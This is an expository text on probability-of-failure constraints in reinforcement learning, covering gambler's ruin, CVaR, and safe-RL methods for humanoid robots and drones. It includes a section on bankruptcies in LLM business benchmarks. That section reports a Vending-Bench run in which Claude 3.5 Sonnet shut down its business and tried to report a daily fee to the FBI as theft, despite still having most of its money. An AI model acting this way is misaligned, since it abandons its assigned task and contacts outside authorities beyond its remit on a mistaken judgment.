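Suppose that heads has probability 0.4 and the gambler has 50 dollars. If he stakes everything, he succeeds with probability 0.4. If he stakes one dollar at a time, we need a short calculation. Write $h(i)$ for the probability of reaching 100 from $i$ dollars. Then $h(0)=0$, $h(100)=1$, and in between

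$$h(i)=0.4\,h(i+1)+0.6\,h(i-1)$$

Splitting the left side into $0.4\,h(i)+0.6\,h(i)$ and rearranging gives

$$h(i+1)-h(i)=1.5\,\big(h(i)-h(i-1)\big)$$

so each dollar adds 1.5 times as much to the probability as the dollar before it. These increments form a geometric series, and since they must add up to 1 over the full 100 dollars,

$$h(i)=\frac{1.5^{\,i}-1}{1.5^{100}-1},\qquad h(50)=\frac{1}{1.5^{50}+1}\approx 1.6\times10^{-9}$$

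The gambler who stakes one dollar at a time succeeds about 1.6 times in a billion. If the probability of winning a flip is $p$, the ruin formula uses $(1-p)/p$ instead of 1.5, except when the coin is fair, where the probability of success is $i/100$. The formula also covers larger fixed stakes when money is counted in units of the stake. For example, a gambler who stakes 10 dollars at a time starts with 5 units and needs 10.

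| Stake per flip | Probability of reaching 100 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 50 |
| 25 | 30.8% | 96 |
| 10 | 11.6% | 192 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 241 |
| 1 | 1.6 in a billion | 250 |

Each dollar the gambler stakes loses him 20 cents on average, so his average final sum is his initial 50 dollars minus a fifth of the average total he stakes. Because he finishes with either 100 dollars or nothing, that sum is also 100 times his probability of success. His probability of success is therefore highest when the average total he stakes is as small as possible. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives this explanation and proves that, when the coin favours the casino, no policy beats staking as much as the rules allow on every flip.

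Other policies can do equally well. With 51 dollars, the gambler can stake 49, or he can stake one dollar and, if he loses, stake the remaining 50. With the best play afterwards, both choices succeed with probability 0.403. The fiftieth dollar raises the best achievable probability by 0.024 and the fifty-first by only 0.003, so the graph of this probability has a kink at 50 dollars. Wang and colleagues show that if the gambler can stake any fraction of a dollar, the graph has such kinks at every scale. Many agents store their estimates in neural networks, which can therefore only approximate this graph.

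The textbook also lets the gambler stake nothing. Like the waiting robot's "wait" action, this option gives the equation for the value solutions that are too large. Wang and colleagues exclude the option, which makes the solution unique when stakes are in whole dollars. If stakes can be arbitrarily small, the equation again has solutions that are too large, because the gambler can always bet too little to reach 0 or 100. Any constant of at least 1 then solves the equation for every capital between 0 and 100.

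### Expected wealth and ruin

Now suppose heads has probability 0.6, and the gambler has no target but stops after ten flips. Each dollar he stakes gains him 20 cents on average, so he maximises his expected wealth by staking everything each time. His expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per flip, or about 6.2 over ten flips. But he keeps his money only if all ten flips come up heads, which happens with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. He is ruined in the other 99.4% of runs, so the average comes entirely from the rare runs in which he finishes with 1,024 times his starting capital.

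A gambler who stakes a fifth of his money on each flip ends, on average, with only about 1.5 times the money he started with, but he never goes bankrupt, provided he can stake fractions of a cent. An agent that maximises expected final wealth will still prefer to stake everything.

This coin also reverses the order of the table when the target is 100 dollars and the starting amount is 50. Staking one dollar at a time fails only about 1.6 times in a billion, while staking everything fails 40% of the time.

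A gambler who never bets has a ruin probability of 0 whatever the odds, and he ends with the money he started with. Many avoidance requirements can be met in a similar way. For example, a robot can avoid hitting anybody by never leaving its charging station. A limit on the ruin probability is therefore of little use unless the agent is also given a task.

One can maximise expected wealth subject to the limit on the probability of ruin, or require a minimum probability of success. Suppose the gambler with the favourable coin and 50 dollars must reach 100 dollars with probability at least 0.99. This requirement rules out both staking everything and not betting. It also keeps the probability of ruin at or below 1%, because a run cannot both reach 100 dollars and end in ruin.

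### Turning failure into a cost

The gambler's state is his capital, so the model contains everything that decides whether he is ruined. Many models leave out money. A delivery company's model might record only where each van is and which orders are open, but a late order that costs 200 dollars would bankrupt the company if it had 50 dollars in the bank and not if it had 10,000. The probability of ruin then depends on more than the state, and the recursive equation for reachability doesn't apply until the modeller adds the bank balance to the state.

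The same goes for any event that depends on an accumulated quantity, such as fuel used or wear on a part. The drawback is that tracking the quantity makes the model larger. A model with 1,000 states grows to 501,000 if it also has to track a balance in whole dollars from 0 to 500.

Once the balance is in the state, bankruptcy is an ordinary set of states, and one can write its probability as an expected cost. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper first published in 2005, give the standard construction. They mark certain states as error states and define the risk of a policy as the probability that a run enters one. From an error state, the run moves to an extra absorbing state. That move costs 1, and every other step costs 0. Since a run can make the move at most once, its total cost is 1 if it fails and 0 if it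 doesn't:

$$\rho_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}c_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the run enters an error state}\mid s_0=s)$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the risk from state $s$ and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. This formulation avoids the problem with the soda-can robot, whose battery could die ten times in one shift and raise the average cost each time. If the run has to continue after a failure, the modeller can instead add a flag to the state to record whether a failure has happened, and apply the cost only on the step that sets the flag.

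Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, count every violation. The total cost is still 0 exactly when the run is safe, but it is higher for a run with three violations than for a run with one, which gives the agent more to learn from than a yes-or-no signal. Because the average cost is no longer the failure probability, they put their limit on the probability that the total cost is 0.

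The construction works only if the cost is undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to go bankrupt at step 300 has an expected discounted cost of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, so it satisfies a limit of 0.05. A policy with a 6% chance of going bankrupt at step 10, and no chance afterwards, has an expected discounted cost of 0.054 and violates the limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk, so relying on it can understate the danger. The discounted risk is the probability of failure if every step has a 1% chance of ending the run for an unrelated reason. That might suit an agent whose job could end at any time, but such a run lasts only about 100 steps on average.

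### Learning under a limit on risk

Geibel and Wysotzki look for the policy with the highest expected return $V$ among those whose risk $\rho$ is at most a chosen limit $\omega$. They give the example of a chemical plant to explain why they keep return and risk separate. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the yield to include the cost of an explosion that could kill people.

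Their algorithm nevertheless uses a weighted criterion as a means of search:

$$\xi V-\rho$$

The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first learns a policy with as little risk as possible. If this policy's risk exceeds ω, the agent has found no way to meet the requirement. Otherwise ξ rises in small steps. After each step, the agent continues learning from its existing estimates until its policy settles, and the search stops when the risk passes ω. The agent keeps separate estimates of return and risk for every state-action pair, so one can check the risk at every stage.

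If return and risk have the same discount factor, maximising this criterion is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ from the original reward when a failure occurs. The algorithm thus tries successively smaller penalties, starting with a very large one, and measures the risk that results from each. Many algorithms for constrained MDPs, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe, instead raise the penalty when the expected cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under the limit.

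Geibel and Wysotzki call their method heuristic. It considers only deterministic memoryless policies, so it would miss a solution like the soda-can robot's coin toss. The estimates may also oscillate if the return is discounted and the risk is not. In that case, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop.

The first test of the algorithm used a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them near the error states. The agent moved in a wrong direction 21% of the time, and the risk from every starting square had to stay below 13%. The policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit on two squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit everywhere and had a value of 0.442, only slightly lower. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy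 between the two that also met the limit everywhere. Even the lowest-risk policy steered the agent towards a goal, because reaching one ended the run and removed any further risk.

In the main experiment, a tank feeds a distillation column. Liquid flows into the tank at a random rate, and the agent sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the agent has to keep the sum of squared deviations from 0.8 small. A run fails if the tank level, which starts at 0.4, leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

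Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that observes the tank level and another that fixes all 16 outflows in advance. They compared both with an analytical solution that Li and colleagues had published in 2002, which also fixes the outflows in advance. The figures are sums of squared deviations, averaged over ten training runs for the learned controllers:

| Controller | Failure limit 20% | Failure limit 10% |
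|---|---|---|
| Learned, observes the level | 0.0076 | 0.020 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.062 |
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.048 |

The controller that observes the level does best under both limits, but it uses information that Li and colleagues' solution doesn't. The learned controller that fixes its outflows in advance does better than their solution under the 20% limit and worse under the 10% limit. The stronger argument for learning is that it doesn't require linear dynamics or normally distributed inflows, both of which Li and colleagues assume. In a harder version of the problem, which limited two chemical concentrations and had inflow concentrations that were not normally distributed, the algorithm's lowest risk was 6.2%, so it could not have met a limit of 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki expect a controller with more information about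 the inflows to do better.

Fixing the outflows in advance also shows how a missing quantity can invalidate the state. If the state were only the time step, it would omit the past outflows, which affect the chance of failure. For example, an agent that remembered keeping the outlet shut would know that the tank was probably too full. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore put all past outflows into the state, which amounts to 15 numbers by the last decision.

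The tank also shows how risk differs from variability. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of 0, the best possible, in every run, so its return has no variance. Yet with the inflows in this experiment, the tank level after four steps averages 0.74 and exceeds 0.75 with a probability of about 0.3. Geibel and Wysotzki tested a method designed to improve the worst-case return, and it learned this controller at every level of risk aversion they tried.

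### Ruin and the size of the loss

A limit on the ruin probability treats all bankruptcies alike. The value-at-risk at the 95% level is a quantile of the loss $L$ in a run, the smallest amount that $L$ exceeds with probability at most 5%. Limiting it still limits the probability of an event, because a value-at-risk of at most 100 means that the loss exceeds 100 in at most 5% of runs. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs, so it also depends on how large the losses in those runs are.

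Suppose two traders each have 100 dollars and lose nothing in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the first loses his 100 dollars, while the second, who trades with borrowed money, loses 1,000 and ends up owing 900. Both have a ruin probability of 5% and a value-at-risk of 0 at the 95% level. But their CVaRs at that level are 100 and 1,000, so a CVaR limit of 200 would allow only the first trader.

Two traders can also have the same CVaR but different ruin probabilities. A trader who loses 500 dollars in 1% of runs, and nothing otherwise, has an average loss of 100 dollars in the worst 5% of runs. The trader without debts has the same CVaR but goes bankrupt five times as often. The ruin probability is the natural measure if all that matters is whether the business survives, and CVaR is more useful if somebody has to cover the losses.

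CVaR has a standard formula that turns it into an expected cost:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here α is the level, such as 0.95, and η is a trial threshold. For the trader with debts, η = 0 gives 0.05 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 1,000. The expectation includes only the part of the total loss above η, so the agent's state must again include the loss so far.

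### Bankruptcies of language-model agents

Some recent benchmarks put a language model in charge of a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a vending machine and 500 dollars, and charged them a fee of 2 dollars a day. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Predicting this event requires both the cash balance and the number of consecutive unpaid days so far. Doing nothing does not prevent bankruptcy, because the fee uses up the starting money in 250 days.

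Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and say that some runs of every model went bankrupt, but they don't report how many. This is hard to reconcile with the net worths they list, since no run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on average, ended with less than 476 dollars. An agent with a high net worth may be unable to pay the daily fee, because net worth includes unsold stock and cash still in the machine. Or Backlund and Petersson may use "bankrupt" more loosely than their own stopping rule does. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed and tried to report the fee to the FBI as theft, although by its own count it still had 476 of its 500 dollars.

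According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the later edition covers a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, and averages its main score over five runs per model. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews such benchmarks and notes that they mainly score agents by accumulated economic outcome. An average of final balances does not show how often agents go bankrupt, and the gambler who staked everything ten times would score very well on it.

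He, Jain and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer to measuring ruin in *YC-Bench*. They tested twelve models from early 2026, three times each, on running a simulated startup for a year with 200,000 dollars. A run ended as soon as the funds fell below zero. Five models made a profit on average, and several went bankrupt at least once. About 47% of the bankruptcies came from accepting work from clients whose tasks turned out to be much larger than advertised. With three runs per model, however, a model's measured bankruptcy rate can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1.

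*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used much larger samples. Six older and mostly small models each played 1,600 games on a simulated slot machine under each of two betting rules. They started each game with 100 dollars and could stop whenever they liked. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the amount bet. When the stake was fixed at 10 dollars, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could choose any stake from 5 to 100 dollars, 5% to 72% did.

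A player who never stops at this machine goes bankrupt with probability 1 under either rule, so these rates largely reflect when the models stopped. In one follow-up comparison with a fixed stake, the model Gemma-2-9B had a bankruptcy rate of only 1%, mostly because it placed a bet in just 21 of 100 games.

In another experiment, the models could leave the game or choose among three gambles with negative expected returns. Asking a model to set its own profit goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. It also made the models choose the most variable gamble more often. That gamble had the same expected return as the least variable one, so expected return alone would not distinguish them.

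## The probability that a robot falls during an episode

A fallen robot, like a bankrupt gambler, is in a state it should have avoided, but a walking robot makes far more decisions than a gambler. A controller that chooses new joint positions 50 times a second makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and any of them could lead to a fall. After a fall, the robot may lie on the floor for the rest of the episode (a run of fixed length), so a single mistake can make it unsafe at hundreds of steps.

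Let $C$ be the set of safe states and $T$ the last step of the episode. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_0\in C,\ s_1\in C,\ \dots,\ s_T\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of the robot's episodes must contain no unsafe states. The requirement covers a fixed number of steps, so it is finitary in the sense of Yang and colleagues, and their result about endless runs does not apply.

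### Multiplying instead of adding

An ordinary return adds up rewards, so a good step can make up for a bad one. No later step can undo a fall. The product

$$\mathbf{1}_C(s_0)\cdot\mathbf{1}_C(s_1)\cdots\mathbf{1}_C(s_T)$$

has this property. Each factor is 1 if that state is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the product is 1 only if the whole episode is safe. Its average over episodes is the safety probability.

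Abate, Prandini and colleagues worked out how to maximise this probability in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2008). A hybrid system combines continuous quantities, such as the temperature of a room, with discrete modes, such as a heater that is on or off. For a model with finitely many states, the calculation starts at the end of the episode and goes backwards:

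$$V_T(s)=\mathbf{1}_C(s),\qquad V_t(s)=\mathbf{1}_C(s)\,\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

$V_t(s)$ is the highest probability of staying safe from step $t$ to the end, starting in state $s$. Its equation multiplies by the first factor where the equation for an expected return adds the reward, so an unsafe state has the value 0 whatever happens next.

Suppose that a robot can be steady, wobbling or fallen. At each step, a steady robot starts to wobble with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays steady. A wobbling robot can take a recovery step, which makes it steady with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes it fall. It can also crouch, which leaves it wobbling with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes it fall. The recursion gives these safety probabilities:

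| Decisions left | Steady | Wobbling | Safest action when wobbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | crouch |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | crouch |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.792 | recovery step |

Crouching is safer near the end of the episode, because the robot never has to get out of the crouch. With three or more decisions left, the recovery step is safer. The action chosen by the safest policy therefore depends on how much time is left.

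Abate and colleagues also used the value function to find the starting states from which a required safety probability is achievable.

### Step risks and episode risks

If the robot falls with the same probability $p$ at every step, regardless of what happened before, it falls during an episode of 500 steps with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{500}$$

If a robot walks for ten seconds and its controller makes 50 decisions a second, a 0.1% risk of falling at each step gives a 39% risk of falling during the episode. To keep the episode risk at 1%, the step risk has to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second would need a step risk of about 0.001%, because the same ten seconds would contain twice as many steps.

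Limiting the risk of every step is also stricter than limiting the risk of the episode. A robot crossing one icy patch might have a 0.5% risk of falling there and almost none elsewhere. It would meet the 1% limit for the episode, but its risk on the ice would be 250 times the step limit.

### Limiting the average number of unsafe steps

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs limit an average cost, and a natural choice is a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. A policy that is unsafe for ten steps in 1% of its episodes then has the same average cost per episode as one that is unsafe for one step in 10% of them, so the limit can't distinguish the two.

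A tight enough limit on the average does imply a limit on the probability. Let $U$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If the episode is unsafe, $U$ is at least 1, and otherwise it is 0. The indicator of an unsafe episode is therefore never larger than $U$, and taking averages gives

$$\Pr(U\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[U]\ =\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Pr(s_t\notin C)$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So if episodes average at most δ unsafe steps, at most a fraction δ of them contain an unsafe step.

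How much this overstates the risk depends on how long the robot stays unsafe:

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\Pr(U\ge 1)\cdot\mathbb{E}[U\mid U\ge 1]$$

If a fallen robot stays down for 400 steps, each fall adds 400 to the count. A limit of 0.01 on the average then allows a fall in only one episode out of 40,000, although the designer would have accepted one in 100. Such a strict limit can rule out most useful ways of walking.

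A designer who knows about the 400 steps could raise the limit from 0.01 to 4. This would give the right probability for falls, but it would also allow a policy that is unsafe for four steps in every episode. Counting only the first unsafe step, with a flag like the one for bankruptcy, makes the average cost equal the probability. Ending the episode at the first unsafe step does the same, but the robot then gets no practice recovering from a bad posture.

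### Why the exact probability is hard to learn from

Robot controllers are usually neural networks, and most training methods estimate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would change the objective. A limit on the exact probability gives the agent only one piece of information per episode. If an untrained robot becomes unsafe in every episode, the product of indicators is 0 every time, whether the robot was unsafe for one step or for 500, so the agent can't tell which actions helped. Chen and Paternain explain that the gradient estimate for the exact probability is correct on average, but varies so much from sample to sample that learning can be slow or fail. Estimates for average costs vary less.

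They compromise by looking at windows of several consecutive steps. A window counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. If the expected number of unsafe windows per episode is at most δ, the union bound again implies that at most a fraction δ of episodes are unsafe. This constraint is the same as the limit on the average number of unsafe steps when each window is one step long, and the same as the exact probability limit when a single window covers the whole episode.

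Chen and Paternain argue that longer windows bring the constraint closer to the exact one. This is true of very long windows, but their experiments used windows of six steps in episodes of 200. A single unsafe step in the middle of an episode belongs to six such windows, so for short violations the limit on unsafe windows is six times as strict as the limit on unsafe steps.

The tested algorithm avoids this problem because it never uses the limit on windows. It gives the agent a bonus λ whenever the last six states were all safe. It raises λ when less than a fraction 1 − δ of episodes are completely safe and lowers it when more are. The window length only determines when the agent receives the bonus, and every version targets the exact probability.

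The experiments used a simulated ball and a simulated car. Each had to run along an avenue without exceeding a speed limit, drive in a circle between two boundaries, and reach goals among obstacles. The target was for 95% of the episodes to be safe. The table gives the return and then the share of safe episodes at the end of training:

| Task | Bonus for each safe step | Bonus for a safe episode | Bonus for six safe steps in a row |
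|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 3, 61% | 380, 87% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 18, 81% | 143, 84% |
| Ball, reach | 0.9, 66% | −0.7, 76% | 1.5, 80% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 71, 87% | 230, 88% |
| Car, circle | 55, 75% | 27, 96% | 64, 82% |
| Car, reach | 1.2, 89% | 0.0, 97% | 1.7, 88% |

The six-step bonus gave the best combination of return and safety on the ball tasks, while on the car tasks it improved one at the expense of the other. It missed the 95% safety target on all six tasks. Only the bonus for a completely safe episode reached the target, on two of the car tasks, where the agents earned little return. In the car's reach task, the agent earned almost none.

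### Sharing out the spare risk over the steps

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have caused many accidents earlier. These accidents don't matter in a simulator, but they can break a real robot.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) describes a method that keeps the exact probability within its limit throughout training if its estimates are accurate. The agent's only task is to find the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy keeps the probability of failure at or below δ. It starts with a baseline policy and that policy's smaller safe set.

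The danger is that a new policy may take slightly more risk at every step, and these small risks add up. Huh and Yang therefore divide the spare risk among the steps beforehand. Suppose that δ is 0.2, and that from a certain state the current policy fails with probability 0.1 and has 200 steps left on average. The spare risk of 0.1 then comes to 0.0005 per step. The algorithm calculates this figure for every state in the current safe set and takes the smallest, ε. It then defines

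$$L(s)=\rho(s)+\varepsilon\,\tau(s),\qquad \varepsilon=\min_s\frac{\delta-\rho(s)}{\tau(s)}$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the current policy's failure probability from state $s$ and $\tau(s)$ is the average number of steps until it fails or the episode ends.

$L$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state and, by construction, at most δ everywhere in the safe set. The new policy may choose any actions for which $L$ does not rise on average from one step to the next. A function that meets this condition is called a Lyapunov function. The average of $L$ over all possible outcomes then never exceeds its starting value. Since every failure contributes at least 1 to that average, the failure probability is at most δ from every state in the old safe set. The new policy is therefore safe from all of those states, and the safe set can only grow.

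Cautious policies rarely go near the edge of the safe set, so the agent learns little about what lies beyond it. Huh and Yang add a second policy that collects the data and takes as much risk as the condition on $L$ permits. In their example, the agent moves along a row of five cells and knows that the three on the left are safe. From the third cell, it moves into the unexplored fourth with probability δ and otherwise turns back. Even if the fourth cell is certain to be deadly, the risk from the third is at most δ.

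The first test of the method used a double integrator, a simple model of an object that a controller pushes back and forth, with random disturbances added. After 100 million steps, the version with the exploring policy found 44% of the true safe set on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated robot arm with two joints, which required neural networks, the exploring version wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary learner. The share of safe states that the exploring version found varied widely across ten runs, reaching 77.7% in the best one.

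The guarantee holds only if the estimates of $\rho$ and $\tau$ are exact, and a neural network's estimates always contain some error. As a precaution, Huh and Yang had the arm's agent switch from the exploring policy to the safest one it had found whenever fewer than 80% of the last 100 episodes had been safe.

### Limiting each update of a humanoid's controller

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict how much an update may change the safety of the whole policy. Write θ for the parameters of the neural network, $V_0(\theta)$ for the negative of the expected return, and $V_1(\theta)$ for the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. For the exact probability,

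$$V_1(\theta)=1-\delta-\Pr\nolimits_\theta(s_0,\dots,s_T\in C)$$

so a policy within the limit has a $V_1$ of at most 0. Ordinary training changes θ in the direction $-\nabla V_0$, in which the return improves fastest. The Caltech algorithm, RSGF-RL, takes the direction ξ that is closest to $-\nabla V_0$ among those with

$$\xi\cdot\nabla V_1(\theta)\ \le\ -\alpha V_1(\theta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,\|\xi\|^2$$

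and moves θ by $h\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. The left side predicts how fast $V_1$ changes in the direction ξ, and the last term on the right allows for the error in this prediction. The constants α and β are settings that the user chooses.

If $V_1$ and both gradients are known exactly and the steps are small enough, each update leaves $V_1$ at no more than $1-\alpha h$ times its previous value. If $\alpha h$ is 0.1, for example, a policy whose safety probability is 5 percentage points above the requirement can lose at most half a point in one update, and a policy 5 points below it must gain at least half a point. A policy that starts within the limit therefore stays within it throughout training.

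Real agents have to estimate all three quantities from a finite number of episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that if training starts within the limit, then with high probability no policy during training exceeds it by more than a margin. This margin depends on the systematic errors of the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks as the agent collects more episodes per update. If training starts outside the limit, the excess shrinks towards the margin. The probability that the guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. A user who wants the original limit to hold can tighten it by the margin before training.

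The proof allows for systematic errors, which earlier versions of the method did not. This makes it possible to combine the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. PPO computes an update, and the agent applies it unchanged if it satisfies the condition above. Otherwise, the agent updates in the closest direction that does.

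#### The substitute for the exact limit

The theory covers the exact probability, but Mestres and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. They found that it tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives so little information. Instead, they required the average total cost to be 0 or less. An unsafe step adds $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to the total, and a safe step subtracts up to $\delta/(T+1)$. The amount subtracted shrinks near the edge of the safe set to encourage the robot to keep its distance.

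For the humanoid, δ was 0.1 and an episode had about 500 steps, so a safe step earned at most 0.0002. The robot could therefore take at most 0.1 unsafe steps per episode on average. By the union bound, at most 10% of episodes would then be unsafe.

This argument requires all steps to count equally, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. Mestres and colleagues prove that discounting weakens the guarantee and calculate by how much. For 500 steps and a factor of 0.99, their formula multiplies the bound of 10% by about 30. This gives an upper bound of about 3, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Tightening the limit by the same factor would restore the guarantee but make the policy even more cautious.

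In practice, late steps probably counted for more than they do in the formula, because the program estimated the cost from short stretches of 24 or 32 steps taken from all parts of an episode. Still, the evidence that the robots were safe has to come from the experiments.

#### Walking, squatting, crawling and flying

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which made 50 decisions a second in episodes of ten seconds. The drone was a small Crazyflie, which made 100. The safe states differed from task to task:

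| Task | Safe states | Unsafe episodes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | base at least 0.67 m high, little sideways or forward lean, centre of pressure within the area of the feet | 10% |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high | 10% |
| Crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% |
| Flying | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and from the edge of the arena | 5% |

In the walking task, a robot that leans too far counts as unsafe even if it regains its balance, so the share of unsafe episodes overstates how often it falls. In the crawling task, the event is unrelated to falling because the robot has to stay low.

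All training took place in simulation, with random disturbances, friction and measurement errors. On the walking task, RSGF-RL broke the safety requirement far less often than PPO with the same task reward, and eventually earned a similar reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which PPO did not. For squatting, Mestres and colleagues compared it with two established methods for limiting average costs. RSGF-RL was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which looks for the best small update that it predicts will stay within the limit. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to PPO, and earned about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe steps did as well as RSGF-RL with the right penalty weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task.

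The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others headed towards the drone. PPO was trained with penalties for coming too close to anything or being about to. It still committed more violations to get a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and reached a comparable return.

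The paper gives these results as training curves averaged over five runs. The learned policies also worked on the real G1 and the real drone without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper reports no failure rates for the real robots, so these tests don't show that the 10% or 5% limit holds outside the simulator.

Mestres and colleagues list several assumptions of their theory that the experiments do not meet. The agent used fewer episodes per update than the theory requires, and its update steps were larger than the convergence result allows. They have no tight bounds on the systematic errors in the estimates. In the crawling task, the height limit fell from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, whereas the theory assumes a fixed limit.

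The experiment used far fewer episodes than the theory requires. The squatting controller has more than 160,000 parameters. If each component of the gradient estimate can be as large as 1, the theory requires about 590 million episodes for a single update to keep the sampling error below 0.1 with 99% confidence. The experiment ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each.

The guaranteed recovery from an unsafe start is also very slow. In the humanoid experiments, αh was 0.00001. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting experiment, the theory guarantees only that an initial excess over the limit shrinks by about 6%. An untrained humanoid will normally start outside the limit, so the theory explains little of the safety the robot eventually reached.

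### The rate at which safety decays

The length of an episode is often chosen only for convenience in training. A robot in use may have to walk for hours. If every step carries some risk, the probability that it never falls tends to 0 under every policy as the walk gets longer, so this probability can't be used to tell which policy is safer.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares policies by how fast the safety probability decreases as the episode gets longer. Suppose the robot always takes a recovery step when it wobbles. If it starts steady, its safety probability after two, three and four decisions is 0.98, 0.962 and 0.944. The ratio of each value to the previous one soon settles at about 0.9815, so in the long run, a robot that hasn't fallen has about a 98.15% chance of staying upright after the next decision. A robot that always crouches when it wobbles has a long-run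 ratio of only 0.9, although crouching is safer when the episode is about to end.

For a fixed policy, one can write a step of the recursion as a multiplication by a matrix. For the robot that takes recovery steps,

$$\begin{pmatrix}Z_{t+1}(\text{steady})\\ Z_{t+1}(\text{wobbling})\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}Z_t(\text{steady})\\ Z_t(\text{wobbling})\end{pmatrix}$$

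where $Z_t(s)$ is the probability of staying safe for $t$ steps from state $s$. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 0.9815. Jang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the safety probability for large $t$ is approximately

$$Z_t(s)\approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\gamma^t$$

Here γ is the largest eigenvalue, φ is its eigenvector and $c$ is a constant. The rate γ is the same for every starting state, and φ shows how safe the states are relative to each other. In the example, φ is 0.815 times as large for wobbling as for steady, so over any long period a robot that starts out wobbling is 81.5% as likely to avoid falling as one that starts out steady.

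Because a learning agent doesn't know the matrix, Jang and colleagues train a neural network ψ, which scores pairs of states and actions, together with an estimate of γ. They train it so that the average score at the next step equals γ times the current score, unsafe states score 0, and the highest score is 1. Other eigenvalues satisfy the same equation, but their contribution vanishes as the update is repeatedly applied and rescaled. The method needs no discount factor, which would distort the probabilities.

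The method trains a safe policy by maximising reward while keeping γ at or above a threshold very close to 1. It enforces this by requiring, at each step, that the average score at the next step be at least the threshold times the current score. In four simulated tasks, the resulting agents combined reward and time until the first failure better than two earlier safe methods and an ordinary learner. One task was to hop forward without letting the body sink too low, and another was to walk with a ball on a plate. Each result came from at most 60 test episodes of 200 or 400 steps, which is too few to measure a failure rate of around 1%.

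Jang and colleagues also used the score to choose actions for a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. They trained the score on 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations. At each step, a controller trained to imitate the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the arm carried out the one with the tenth-highest score. In 20 trials, the arm spilled or collided less often than it did with the same controller without the score, or with a controller trained only on the successes. Always taking the highest-scoring action worked less well. They attribute this to unusual actions, whose safety is hard to judge from the training data.

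The proof assumes that the robot can get from any safe state to any other without failing, and that the system is random enough not to repeat a fixed cycle. Jang and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic for most robots. They warn that the method can overestimate safety early in training and that it needs examples of failure to learn from.

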